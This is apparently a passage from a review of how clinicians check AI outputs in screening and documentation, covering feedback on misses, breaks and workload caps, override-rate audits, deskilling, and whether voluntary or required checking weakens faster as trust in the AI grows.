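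In screening, feedback on missed cases can take years to arrive. Its content may also matter. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people got feedback after every trial, perhaps because nearly all of it was that nothing had been there. Giving feedback only on misses avoids this problem. Individual feedback and coaching changed how clinicians at the Kenyan clinics responded to warnings, although those results cover only months.

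Compulsory breaks and daily caps both limit volume, but they need separate arguments. Breaks are meant to keep attention from fading, and the English data give little support for them in mammography. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length readers choose. A daily cap, like the American limit on cervical smears, protects the time available for each case. That is worthwhile even if attention never fades, because even a fully alert reader may not finish searching an image in 20 seconds.

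Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians override the AI and audit their skill without it, and says both ideas still need testing. An override rate is easy to collect, but the NHS chest X-ray study shows how hard it is to interpret without known answers. Days without AI are a natural way to audit skill, but they may not be enough to preserve it, since the Polish doctors had many such days and their detection rate on those days fell.

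### Whether voluntary checking declines faster

People who can choose whether to check can also become careless as their trust in the AI grows. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a field study in which logistics experts came to trust an AI over time, even though they recognised its imperfections. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, suggests that respondents' trust may have moved towards over-reliance on AI for complex technical tasks.

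*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that researchers have hardly tested whether people who trust a chatbot more check it less in everyday use, and that checking could instead become a routine people keep up whatever their level of trust. The Swedish scribe data weakly support that idea, since clinicians kept spending as long on the notes they did edit.

No study has followed required and voluntary checks of the same AI output to see which weakens first. Comparing the Swedish clinicians with the NHS readers can't show this, because one study measured editing and the other measured agreement, in different tasks and over different periods.

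Voluntary checking could weaken more than required checking, because reviewers can become careless about which cases they open as well as how closely they read them. A required check keeps its coverage, so carelessness reduces only the catch rate. In the theory section's example, the required check caught 76 of 200 errors and the well-aimed voluntary check caught 84. If both catch rates fall by a quarter, the totals drop to 57 and 63. If the voluntary reviewers also become worse at choosing cases, so that the ones they open contain 45 percent of the errors instead of 60, they catch only 47.

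That assumes required and voluntary checkers would become equally careless, and there is no evidence that they would. A reviewer who opens only the cases that worry her finds errors in a larger share of them, which may keep her attentive for longer than a reviewer who must open hundreds of correct outputs. A decline in required checking would also be harder to detect. Screen logs show within weeks if voluntary checkers stop opening drafts, but required checkers can keep opening and signing drafts without reading them, and a hospital is unlikely to notice unless it plants errors in some drafts.
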